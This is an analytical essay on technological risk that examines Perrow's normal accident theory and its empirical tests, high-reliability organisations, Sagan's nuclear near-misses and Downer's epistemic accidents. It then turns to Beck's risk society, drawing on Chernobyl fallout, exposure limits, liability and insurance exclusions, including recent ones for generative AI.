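In 1981 Perrow wrote that the possible combinations of events grow "geometrically" as plants become larger and more complex. The simplest case is two parts affecting each other. In a system of n parts, each part can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

Ten parts have 45 possible pairs, and 1,000 parts have 499,500, so multiplying the number of parts by 100 multiplies the number of pairs by 11,100. Parts can also interact in threes, and 1,000 parts have more than 166 million possible trios. The total number of combinations of all sizes grows geometrically, roughly doubling with each new part.

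These figures count possible combinations and do not give an accident rate. Most pairs of parts in a plant cannot affect each other at all, and most parts work most of the time. Let p be the probability that a given part is faulty at a given moment, and c the share of pairs that would do harm if both parts were faulty. If faults occur independently, the expected number of harmful pairs at that moment is

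[n(n − 1)/2] × c × p²

Operators at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves and that they expected one or two to be out of position at any time. If n is 1,000 and p is one in a thousand, there will be about half a pair of misplaced valves on average, before multiplying by c. A plant with ten times as many valves would have about a hundred times as many such pairs. But better parts can make up for a larger system. If the valves were also ten times as reliable, p² would fall by a factor of a hundred and the average would stay at half a pair.

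Perrow could object to this calculation because faults are often not independent. A fire or a power cut can disable a pump and its backup together. He could also object that nobody knows c, because it includes interactions that nobody has thought of.

### Which technologies to keep

Perrow sorts technologies by their potential for catastrophe and by the cost of doing without them. He recommends:

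- abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because they could cause catastrophes and he thinks the alternatives are cheap enough
- restricting some marine transport and DNA research, which are risky but offer benefits that are harder to replace
- tolerating and improving chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road transport

Besides complexity and coupling, these verdicts depend heavily on the potential for catastrophe, which includes component failure accidents, and on the economic cost of alternatives. In 1981 Perrow argued that nuclear plants produced about 12 per cent of American electricity, while non-nuclear plants had more than twice that much capacity idle. But much of the replacement power would have come from burning fossil fuels, and he had left their ordinary pollution out of his analysis. Including it would have weakened the case for abandoning nuclear power.

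Perrow also proved too optimistic about chemical plants. He classed them with nuclear plants as complex and tightly coupled, but noted that petrochemical plants had so far caused little suffering compared with other disasters. The Bhopal leak happened in December of the year his book came out. He had warned against judging nuclear power by its short record of few deaths, and the same warning applied to chemical plants.

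### When more power brings more surprise

Perrow attributes surprise to a system's structure, so on his theory more power brings more surprise only where it comes with more complexity and tighter coupling. More power doesn't always come with both. Jet engines are more powerful than the piston engines they replaced in airliners, but *Accidents, Normal* describes them as less complex. Air traffic controllers handle far more flights than they once did, but separate lanes and rules about the distance between aircraft have given them more slack.

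Commercial pressure often pushes the other way. A chemical plant saves fuel by using waste heat from one process to warm another, but a failure in either can upset both. American utilities adopted a reactor design from the nuclear navy and scaled it up to produce cheaper electricity. In the Babcock & Wilcox version, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other companies' designs. Perrow notes that this design also let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved money. In these cases the owners got more output by giving up slack or connecting separate parts.

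A powerful technology can also become more complex by affecting more of its surroundings. Dams are linear on Perrow's chart, but the water behind a large one presses on the rock below. In the ten years after engineers dammed the Colorado River to create Lake Mead in 1935, about 6,000 minor earthquakes shook an area that had previously had none. Perrow calls such surprises "eco-system accidents", and he expected people to accidentally interfere with nature more often as scientists learned to reproduce more of its processes. He comes close to Jonas here, because the growing reach of technology is a source of complexity.

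In the 1960s the US Army disposed of contaminated water from a chemical weapons plant near Denver by forcing it into a well two miles deep. Six weeks after it began, the area had its first earthquake in eighty-one years, and many more followed. Within a year people suspected the well. The army denied that it could be the cause and kept pumping.

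## Tests of normal accident theory and the objections to it

Perrow's case studies show how small failures can combine in a complicated plant. To find out whether complicated plants have more accidents, researchers must compare them with simpler plants that do the same job. Oil refineries are good for this comparison because there are many of them, their designs differ, and American companies must report accidental releases of hazardous substances above a set quantity.

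### Counting releases from refineries

Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University made this comparison. He began with 36 refineries in his doctoral research, then published *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), a test of Perrow's theory.

In his doctoral research, Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes, with points where staff monitor and control conditions such as temperature, pressure and flow. His index of complexity is the largest number of different states that the whole refinery could be in. If Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of values that condition k can take at point j of process i, the index multiplies all of these numbers together:

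C = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ ∏ₖ Qᵢⱼₖ

Three readings that can each be low, normal or high allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, and ten allow 59,049. Wolf judged coupling by the type of process. He classed continuous processes as tightly coupled because their steps follow a fixed order with little slack, and batch processes as more loosely coupled because their timing is more flexible.

Refineries that combined high complexity with tight coupling had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, then examined 70 US refineries over 1993–97 and found that a refinery's resources were related to how often it had releases. He suggested that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. For example, a manager who sells the spare pump and cuts the night shift removes slack that the process would have allowed.

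Wolf's result had a p-value of .01, meaning that if resources made no difference, a relationship at least this strong would appear in about one sample in a hundred. This is decent evidence that the relationship exists, but the p-value doesn't measure how many releases a better-funded refinery would avoid.

Correlations like these can have other explanations. A larger refinery has more control points, so it scores higher on the index, but it also has more pipes that can leak. It could have more releases even if its failures never interacted. Poorer refineries may be older, and an expensive accident can leave a refinery short of money.

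Counting releases is also an imperfect test of Perrow's theory, which is about accidents in which several failures interact. Many releases are probably simpler, such as a leak from one corroded pipe, and the count includes both kinds. Wolf's evidence therefore suggests that complicated, tightly coupled refineries are more dangerous, but not that interacting failures are the reason. Perrow, less cautiously, wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that an early version of Wolf's work supported and even extended his theory.

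### Measuring complexity in a lighting system

Wolf's index only works for refineries. John Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, wanted a measure for computer-controlled machinery, partly because some mining machines had moved or started up unexpectedly. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, represented a system's requirements as a graph, with dots for the variables and arrows showing which variables depend on which. One of his fifteen measures was the number of independent paths through the graph. With e arrows and n dots, this is

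V = e − n + 2

Four dots in a row have three arrows and one path. Adding four more arrows between the same dots raises the number of paths to five.

Sammarco then asked 32 volunteers to do three tasks on a simulated office lighting system. Each volunteer used a complex and a simpler version for every task and rated both from 1 to 5. The median ratings for predictability were about 2.5 for the complex version and between 4.4 and 5 for the simpler one. Five of the fifteen measures correlated with the ratings, and a count of paths had the strongest correlation.

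Sammarco discarded the answers of four volunteers who had given nearly everything top marks, because observers' notes suggested much lower ratings. This may have exaggerated the difference between the two versions, since a person who gives both top marks reports no difference. But four people out of 32 could hardly explain such a wide gap. The experiment supports one step in Perrow's argument, that people find more interconnected systems harder to predict. It did not examine accidents, and Sammarco did not try to measure coupling.

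### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite question of how some organisations did very dangerous work with so few disasters. Their main examples were US air traffic control and Navy aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short, moving runway close to fuel and weapons.

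Researchers who studied aircraft carriers thought the crews had solved the dilemma that Perrow considered insoluble. Officers ran the ship through a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing without asking anyone. At least three people controlled the setting of the gear that catches a landing plane, so someone would probably notice if one of them made a mistake. Crews also treated small errors as warnings and tried to learn from them. The researchers concluded that organisations with the right habits could avoid the accidents Perrow thought inevitable.

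Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson reply that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass this test. They add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities.

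Their more damaging objection is that neither aircraft carriers nor air traffic control is both complex and tightly coupled. Controllers have slack because aircraft fly well apart, and a carrier in peacetime can delay its flights or send them elsewhere. La Porte himself wrote, with Paula Consolini, that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work, but Perrow was worried about systems whose operators lack that knowledge.

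The sailor's authority to stop a landing also depends on special circumstances. There is little other traffic at sea, so a pilot can almost always break off a landing safely. At a busy airport, doing so can send the aircraft towards another one taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues mention recent near misses of this kind in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). The operators at Three Mile Island also had no option that was almost always safe.

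The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations that already had good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. Someone would need to make that comparison to show that the aircraft carriers' habits prevent accidents.

### Sagan's study of nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared normal accident theory with high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard test for Perrow and expected high-reliability theory to do better, because the military had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

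He found a long series of near-accidents instead. One happened during the Cuban missile crisis, on the night of 25 October 1962. A guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was wired incorrectly and sounded the signal for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots believed war had begun, and they were already moving down the runway when the base learned of the mistake and sent a car to stop them.

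Sagan also described how a safeguard could have produced false evidence of an attack. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so its crew could check whether the base still existed if the radar went silent. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, the radar and the bomber could have gone silent together, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

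Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better, but he thought it needed more about organisations, whose members have limited attention and knowledge and protect their own group's interests. After a near-accident, officers might blame a junior person or describe the episode as proof that the safeguards worked, so the organisation learned little.

Perrow welcomed these additions as further reasons why accidents are inevitable. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins disagrees, arguing in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that attempts to bring in group interests and power "actually replace rather than expand the theory".

 

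If accidents happen because officers hide their mistakes, better management could prevent many of them without changing the weapons or the warning system.

Leveson and colleagues point out that the near-accidents could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. One way to decide is to ask what stopped each sequence of events. At Volk Field it was a late phone call and a fast car, which looks more like luck than design. But other barriers remained, because a fighter in the air still needed a target before it could start a war.

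### Few disasters fit the definition

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger or the oil tanker Exxon Valdez as system accidents, because all four came from avoidable mistakes. He disagreed with the reviewer of his second edition in MIT Technology Review, who wrote in March 2000 that they had borne out his warnings "perfectly". Hopkins turns Perrow's point into a general objection that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents.

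Perrow can reply that investigators tend to find mistakes because they look for them. Government inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had a gas leak. After the leak, they called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. Perrow also notes that nobody investigates the plants that had the same faults and no accident. If investigators can nearly always find someone to blame, they will record some system accidents as ordinary negligence.

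This is a reasonable warning about accident reports, but it leaves Perrow with few clear examples. It also doesn't help with the disasters he blames on avoidable mistakes. He attributes those to production pressure, biased investigations and companies that leave the public to bear the cost of accidents. These causes may well get worse as an industry grows, but they are not failures of foresight in a complex system.

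### Terms that are hard to measure

Hopkins calls Perrow's concepts ill-defined, and Leveson and colleagues show the problems this can cause. Perrow's chart puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet commercial aircraft have a very low accident rate. The chart classes mining as loosely coupled, though it has historically been very dangerous. Perrow could answer that the chart is about system accidents, while most deaths in mines have simpler causes. But testing the theory would then require counting system accidents, and people would have to agree on which accidents qualify.

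Perrow himself admitted in a footnote that he may have judged some systems' complexity and coupling partly from how often they had system accidents. If so, the chart can't be used as evidence that complexity causes accidents, because he used the accidents to draw it.

Leveson and colleagues recommend classifying individual designs, roughly as Wolf did with refineries, since two plants in the same industry can differ greatly. They also agree with Perrow that complexity makes surprises more likely, and one of their examples supports this more strongly than his do. In 1999, the legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced a brief false signal as they unfolded during its descent. Engineers knew this was normal, but the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Every part had worked as specified, so the accident doesn't fit Perrow's definition, which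 requires several failures.

Dulac and colleagues reject Perrow's conclusion that normal accidents are inevitable. Perrow argued that safeguards add complexity, but this mainly applies to backups and extra protective equipment. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, remove an unnecessary connection or use plugs that only fit the correct socket. Some protection works even if nobody predicted the cause of the accident. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which are useful whatever makes the ship sink.

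Hopkins's work on the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia supports the same conclusion. Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) describes a standard method in which engineers systematically try to imagine everything that might go wrong in a plant. The investigation found that the company had done this for only some of the risks at Longford. Engineers can't imagine everything, but a company that hasn't tried can't claim that nobody could have foreseen an accident.

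### A prediction without a date

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable, partly because if a nuclear plant runs for forty years without a serious accident, Perrow can say that the accident hasn't happened yet. They also point out that people can redraw the boundaries of a system. If the system at Three Mile Island was the plant, several failures interacted in a confusing way, but if it included the supplier, whose engineers had already described the danger, the accident looks more like a failure to pass on a memo.

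A little arithmetic shows why the word "inevitable" is so hard to test. If an accident has the same probability p every year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

This approaches 100% as T grows, however small p is. An accident with a yearly probability of one in a million is therefore inevitable in the long run, but nobody would abandon a technology for that reason alone.

A safe record can still count against a claim about how often accidents happen. If the yearly probability of an accident is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n. Leveson and colleagues noted in 2009 that there had been no accidental nuclear detonation in more than sixty years. Sixty years without a detonation is good evidence against a yearly probability above about 5%, but weak evidence against 2%, because even then the chance of such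 a record would be about 30%. When accidents are this rare, a record this short gives little support to either side.

Silvast and Kelman still want designers to learn the theory, because they think societies keep building systems as if it were false. Perrow did once accept evidence against his own view. Before 2000, many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and people feared that they would fail together on 1 January. Perrow regarded the date as a kind of test. Some systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Afterwards he gave the repairs much of the credit, but also conceded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought".

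### Accidents caused by false beliefs

The sociologist John Downer thinks some accidents are unavoidable for a different reason. He calls them epistemic accidents, because they happen when engineers have good grounds for a belief about their design that turns out to be false.

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of its cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots managed to land.

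The designers expected the metal skin to crack eventually. They fitted straps to stop a crack from spreading, and they believed the skin would then fold open in a small flap and let the air out safely. On the Aloha aircraft, however, the glue between overlapping sheets of metal had failed, which put more load on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at many rivet holes along the same row and joined up, and the straps did not stop the tear.

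Downer argues that more testing could not have removed this sort of risk entirely. A test always differs from real use in countless ways, and engineers have to decide which differences matter. They do so using the same understanding of metal that the test is supposed to check. If that understanding is wrong, an aircraft can pass the test and still fail in service.

The case is less clear than Downer suggests, because people already knew about part of the problem. Boeing had warned airlines about the failing glue years earlier, and the official investigation blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage. Downer could reply that the damage seemed less urgent than it was because people believed the fuselage skin would tear open in safe flaps. In that case, the accident involved both a disregarded warning and a false belief about what the damage could lead to.

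Epistemic accidents need neither complexity nor tight coupling, since one false belief about how a sheet of metal behaves can cause one. Downer expects them mostly in innovative designs, where engineers have little experience to correct their beliefs. He also thinks people can learn much more from them than from Perrow's normal accidents. A false belief about metal fatigue affects every aircraft whose design relies on it, while an unlucky combination of failures may never happen again. After the Aloha accident, regulators and manufacturers paid far more attention to how small cracks join up in old aircraft.

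This gives a better reason than Perrow's to expect surprises from new technology, but also a reason to expect fewer of them as a design ages. Whether the total number of surprises rises depends on how quickly people introduce new designs compared with how quickly they learn from old ones.

Perrow's theory is still useful for choosing between two refinery designs. It gives some reason to expect more surprises from the design with more connections and less slack, and Wolf's results are modest evidence for this. The case that serious accidents are inevitable is much weaker, because it holds only if the refinery can't be simplified or given more slack. Even then, the theory provides no way to estimate whether to expect a serious accident in ten years or in ten thousand.

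## Ulrich Beck on risks produced and denied by institutions

Perrow's operators did not know what was happening because their plant was hard to understand. Beck was more interested in people who live a long way from the plant and have to rely on someone else to tell them whether the milk is safe. He thinks they often stay ignorant because of the way laboratories, ministries and courts work. In *Risk Society*, he describes this as a result of industry's success, in roughly these steps:

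1. Industry succeeds. Most people in rich countries no longer go hungry, so they become less willing to accept damage as the price of growth.
2. Meanwhile, side effects build up that nobody can see, smell or taste.
3. People therefore depend on experts to tell them what they are eating, drinking and breathing.
4. The institutions that certify safety also helped to produce the danger, for example by licensing the chemicals.
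5. Any harm has so many possible causes that the victims cannot hold anyone liable. In his later work, Beck calls this "organized irresponsibility".
6. The public stops trusting these institutions, and decisions that companies and engineers used to make among themselves become political.

Because the theory predates Chernobyl, the fallout is a fairly good test of each step.

### The fallout from Chernobyl

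By the mid-1980s, nuclear plants generated about 70 per cent of the electricity in France and Belgium, so the industry had succeeded. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded. *Risk and the New Modernity* (Carter, 1993) compares the immediate death toll to that of a minor air disaster. But radioactive material drifted over most of the Northern Hemisphere, and *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) estimates that it reached nearly 400 million people.

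The fallout fits Beck's second step only in part, because it arrived within days rather than building up over decades. But nobody could perceive it, and it fell very unevenly. At the same distance from the reactor, places where it rained received 15 to 20 times as much as places that stayed dry. Parts of southern Bavaria had more than 20 times as much radioactive caesium on the ground as the area around Hamburg.

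The farmer therefore needed experts, who gave their results in becquerels per kilogram. One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. To find out what this means for someone's health, one has to convert it into a dose, roughly as follows:

dose = C × M × k

Here C is the number of becquerels per kilogram of food, M is the number of kilograms eaten, and k is the dose from swallowing one becquerel. For an adult who swallows caesium-137, k is about 0.000013 millisieverts. That summer, the European Community limited radioactive caesium in most imported foods to 600 becquerels per kilogram. Someone who ate 100 kilograms of food at this limit would have received about 0.8 millisieverts, roughly a third of what people get from natural sources in a year. According to Hohenemser and Renn, no country had an adequate programme for explaining such things to its citizens.

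The authorities also contradicted each other. Hohenemser and Renn found that governments did not all start from the same safe dose, although internationally agreed levels existed. Even governments that agreed on a dose could set different limits for lettuce if one expected its citizens to eat more of it. In West Germany, the federal government's advisers recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse set its limit at 20. Local officials often reasoned that if they could achieve a lower level, they should demand it. This principle is sensible, but a parent in Frankfurt, in Hesse, could reasonably conclude from the two limits that one of the authorities was wrong.

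Official decisions affected how much radioactivity people swallowed. Radioactive iodine in milk peaked at around 100 becquerels per litre on the German side of Lake Konstanz, where farmers kept their cows off the fresh grass, and at around 1,000 on the Swiss side, where the cows went on grazing.

### Whether governments played down the danger

The governments that declared food safe had also licensed nuclear plants, and some owned the plants. Beck would expect them to play down the danger, and the French government did. In early May, its agriculture ministry falsely announced that distance had spared France entirely. On average, France had received less than a third as much caesium per square metre as West Germany, so there was a case for doing little, which the ministry could have made without denying the fallout. In a survey, 63 per cent of French people thought their government was not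 telling the truth.

It is harder to show that governments with more nuclear power generally protected their citizens less. Hohenemser and Renn compared countries by the share of the first year's radiation dose that they prevented. Austria, which was dismantling its only reactor, prevented about half, while France and Belgium prevented almost none. Across thirteen countries, however, the correlation between the share of the dose prevented and nuclear power's share of electricity was only 0.36, which could easily be chance. The correlation with the size of the expected dose was 0.70, so governments seem to have acted mainly where the expected dose was higher.

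Institutions can also spread false beliefs without hiding anything. In their introduction to Beck's book, Lash and Wynne describe sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain had washed caesium onto their hills. Government scientists expected the contamination to fade within weeks, but on some farms restrictions on selling sheep lasted until 2012. The scientists had based their prediction on what they knew about clay soils, but the peat on the hills held caesium in a form that grass kept taking up.

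Many farmers began to suspect that the nearby nuclear plant at Sellafield had contaminated the hills years earlier. The scientists replied that they could tell the two sources apart, but the farmers had to take this on trust from people who had just been wrong. Some farmers also kept quiet about their suspicions because their sons, daughters or neighbours worked at Sellafield, so the authorities could not reliably judge local opinion from people's silence.

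### What exposure limits leave out

Beck regards exposure limits as permission to poison people a little. He tells a story about a gang of poisoners who assure a judge that each of them gave the victim less than the permitted amount. He uses it to mock rules that limit each chemical separately, although people swallow and breathe the chemicals together.

Toxicologists have a partial answer. If Eᵢ is a person's exposure to chemical i and Lᵢ is the limit for it, they can add up the shares:

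H = E₁/L₁ + E₂/L₂ + … + Eₙ/Lₙ

Someone exposed to ten pesticides at 30 per cent of their limits has broken no limit, but H, the sum of each exposure divided by its limit, is 3, which is a reason for concern. The US Environmental Protection Agency recommended this method in 1986, the year Beck's book came out, so he exaggerates in saying that regulators give no thought to combined effects. But the sum relies on the assumption that the chemicals act in similar ways, and it can only include chemicals that someone has tested. Beck cites an American warning that more than four million compounds existed and that scientists knew very little about what most of them did to people.

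Beck's complaint about separate limits is stronger for pesticides than for Chernobyl, because radioactive caesium and iodine harm people in similar enough ways for scientists to add their effects in a single unit, the sievert.

He also objects to averages. In the mid-1980s, more than a hundred groups of West German parents campaigned against air pollution because their children had attacks of croup, a swelling of the airways. By Beck's account, studies had found surprisingly many attacks at 200 micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre, half the legal limit. The parents also discovered that officials had averaged readings from badly polluted streets with readings from leafy suburbs, which brought the result below the limit, and they pointed out that this average did not describe the air their children breathed.

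### Why nobody pays for the cancers

Chernobyl fits Beck's claim about liability because it was difficult to connect the explosion with any particular illness hundreds of kilometres away, even though it was clear which reactor had exploded. Hohenemser and Renn attribute the accident to major design flaws and management errors, and a Soviet court sent the plant's director to a labour camp.

Poland's population could expect a combined dose of about 150,000 person-sieverts over fifty years. Very roughly, scientists expect one additional cancer death for every 50 to 100 person-sieverts, so the fallout would kill between 1,500 and 3,000 Poles. But about one person in five dies of cancer anyway, or around 7.5 million of the Poles alive at the time. If someone in Kraków later died of cancer, the probability that Chernobyl was the cause would be at most about

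3,000 / 7,500,000 = 0.04%

A court that asks whether the fallout more probably than not caused a particular death would reject every family's claim, including up to 3,000 that were correct. The number of correct claims could be zero, because the estimate extrapolates from much higher doses at Hiroshima, and some scientists think very low doses do no harm.

Beck argues that strict standards of proof protect polluters in this way. A scientist who refuses to accept a connection without proof is being careful, but if the law does the same, it treats an unproven harm as nonexistent. He prefers the approach of Japanese courts, which had begun to accept a statistical link between pollution and disease as sufficient evidence. This approach helps when pollution makes a disease noticeably more common in one town, but it would not have helped the Poles, because 3,000 deaths would not be detectable among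 7.5 million.

In Beck's other examples, even the source of the harm is hard to identify. Fertiliser pollutes the soil, but the farmer says that European farm policy forces him to produce more, the manufacturer says that its product is legal, and the ministry licensed the product but does not farm the land. Each contributes a little and can truthfully say that the damage would have happened without them.

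### What distrust changed

Opposition to nuclear power rose in every country for which Hohenemser and Renn had polls. It rose by about 30 percentage points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, 12 in France and 6 in the United States. The increase correlated closely (0.82) with how much radiation people in each country had received. Nearly half of the increase remained a year later.

This supports what Beck says about distrust, but it suggests the public was less helpless than he implies. People couldn't perceive the radiation, and officials confused them, but newspapers and broadcasters reported the measurements fairly accurately. On average, citizens seem to have formed a reasonable idea of how badly the fallout affected their own country.

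The political effects varied. West Germany created a federal environment ministry within six weeks of the accident, and Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987. France kept building reactors, even though many of its citizens thought the government had misled them.

### Three kinds of danger

Beck's later work distinguishes more carefully between kinds of danger. *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties* separates three:

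- Natural threats, such as earthquakes, come from outside society, and people can blame them on God or nature.
- Calculable risks, such as car accidents, happen often enough for insurers to estimate their probability and compensate the victims with money.
- Manufactured uncertainties, such as the long-term effects of nuclear waste, come from human decisions, and nobody can work out their probability from past cases. Society imposes them on everyone, so individuals can't opt out.

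The categories overlap. The earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011 were natural, but people had chosen where to build the reactors. Dangers can also move from one category to another. Nobody could have calculated the risk of driving when the first cars appeared, but that soon changed once there were enough accidents to count. The danger of a new technology may therefore be uncertain only because the technology is new, whereas Beck's argument requires dangers that stay incalculable.

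### Testing Beck's claim about insurance

Insurance offers a way to check institutions' claims about risk, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a danger. Beck wrote that nuclear plants were "not privately insured or insurable". Taken literally, this is false, since private insurers have covered American reactors since 1957. After Three Mile Island, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

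Private insurers in the United States would not cover the worst nuclear accidents. In 1957 they offered $60 million of coverage per reactor, while a government study estimated that a major accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the total, so most of the loss in such an accident would have fallen on the victims. In Japan, private insurers excluded earthquakes from their reactor coverage. After the Fukushima accident, compensation came to more than 10 trillion yen, and the state had to advance the plant's owner most of the money.

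Insurers can refuse to cover a danger even when they know its probability, so a refusal does not necessarily support Beck. Suppose a company insures 10,000 houses, each worth $300,000 and each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year. It can expect about ten fires, costing $3 million. If the fires are independent, it will have more than twenty in only about one year in 600, so reserves of $6 million are nearly always enough. Now suppose it insures a single plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $3 billion of damage. The expected loss is still $3 million, but if the accident happens, the same reserves will cover only 0.2 per cent of the damage. The company may turn down the plant because of the size of the possible loss, even though it knows the odds.

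Terrorism is a harder case for Beck. Before the attacks of September 2001, most American commercial policies covered it at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers tens of billions of dollars, and many reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, then stopped covering terrorism. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wordings, drafted terrorism exclusions, and most states had approved them by early 2002. In November 2002, Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover again and promised that the government would share the largest losses.

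The sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle studied this episode in a 2004 article and argued that Beck had misunderstood insurers, who often take on dangers they cannot calculate. Insurers use scenarios and educated guesses, raise prices, limit what they will pay and treat the uncertainty as a business opportunity. This is good evidence against the idea that insurers cover only risks they can calculate. But the American market recovered with a public guarantee, so its recovery does not show that insurers would have carried the worst losses alone.

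ISO has since written artificial intelligence exclusions for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big I, an American association of insurance agents, reports that the forms took effect in January 2026. Verisk, ISO's parent company, said they would let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure". The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI, meaning systems that are trained on data and can produce text, images, code or other content.

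In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the lawyer Alana McMullin says she has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use three of ISO's AI exclusions. Such a filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain it.

Excluding generative AI from insurance policies doesn't show that its risks are incalculable. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), the filing that introduced the exclusion also included exclusions for assault and human trafficking. Assault is an old danger with abundant statistics, and insurers may exclude it because they want to charge for it separately or leave it to someone else. The law firm Fenwick reports that some insurers now explicitly cover AI losses, although more exclude them. It compares this with cyberattacks, which older policies didn't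 mention and insurers later excluded before eventually selling separate cover.

If AI follows the same path, its risks will turn out to have been partly calculable but short of data. Cyber insurance is a less reassuring precedent for the largest losses, because a single fault in widely used software could produce thousands of claims at once. The three cases suggest that Beck is wrong to call the new dangers uninsurable as a class. He is closer to the truth about their worst outcomes, for which private insurers usually cap payouts and the state or the victims bear the rest.

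### Class, cholera and missing data

Beck wrote in 1986 that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He expected pollution to have a boomerang effect, eventually harming the people who had profited from it. Rain carrying fallout from Chernobyl did fall on prosperous Bavaria. But Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, objects that Beck glosses over inequalities that have grown worse, and that dangers still fall unevenly. A 1987 American study published by the United Church of Christ found that areas with a commercial hazardous waste site had, on average, twice the proportion of ethnic minority residents as areas without one. Incomes near the sites were also lower than in the surrounding counties. Richer people can usually move away from a waste dump, but not from pollution carried by the weather.

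Beck had already written in *Risk Society* that wealth gathers at the top and risks at the bottom. After Hurricane Katrina and the Indian Ocean tsunami, he went further in his lecture *Living in the world risk society* (2006), calling it the first law of his theory that "catastrophic risk follows the poor". In *World at Risk* (2008), he added that the people who make risky decisions often export the danger to poor countries or future generations. This is a sensible correction, but it gives up much of his original claim. He still says in the 2006 lecture that exposure to risk is replacing class as the main inequality, but if exposure follows the poor, it mostly adds to class inequality rather than replacing it.

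Critics can also object that older societies endangered themselves. Beck accepts this and mentions nineteenth-century sailors who fell into the Thames and choked on its fumes. He replies that people could smell that danger, whereas they cannot perceive modern dangers with their senses.

Cholera is a problem for this reply. In 1854, water from a pump in Broad Street, London, killed hundreds of people after sewage had leaked into the well. One victim was a widow who had moved to Hampstead but liked the taste so much that she had the water brought to her. The physician John Snow traced the outbreak to the pump, but a government committee rejected his explanation. Most officials believed that bad smells caused disease, so their sense of smell misled them. The danger was partly man-made and imperceptible, an expert had to find it, and an official body denied it, more than a century before the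 period Beck calls the risk society. Fallout can spread much further than water from a well, but this is again a difference of degree.

Mythen's other main objection is that Beck relies on a few spectacular examples, such as nuclear accidents and genetic engineering, and assumes without much evidence that people now worry about these more than about wages or housing. Beck also tends to treat calculable and hypothetical dangers alike. Mythen does give Beck some credit, because surveys find people fear nuclear technology and chemical weapons much more than smoking or alcohol.

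In his 2006 lecture, Beck replies that a risk is the anticipation of a catastrophe. People who expect disasters will act on that expectation, so it is "irrelevant" to his theory whether the world is objectively safer than before. He recalls a colleague telling him at a British conference that the theory had a German taste of security and wealth. A couple of months later, Britain was in a crisis over BSE, a cattle disease that people can catch from beef.

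This defence works if the theory is about what people fear. But a society can become more anxious while its technology becomes safer, so Beck would need evidence about the dangers themselves, rather than about growing fear, to show that power is outgrowing foresight.

### How science can add to the uncertainty

Jonas thinks people lack foresight because science cannot predict enough, and Perrow thinks complex systems defeat the people who run them. Beck thinks institutions also decide how much anyone gets to know. In *World at Risk*, he asks who determines whether a product is dangerous, who has to prove it, what counts as proof and who compensates the victims. He calls the rules on these matters "relations of definition".

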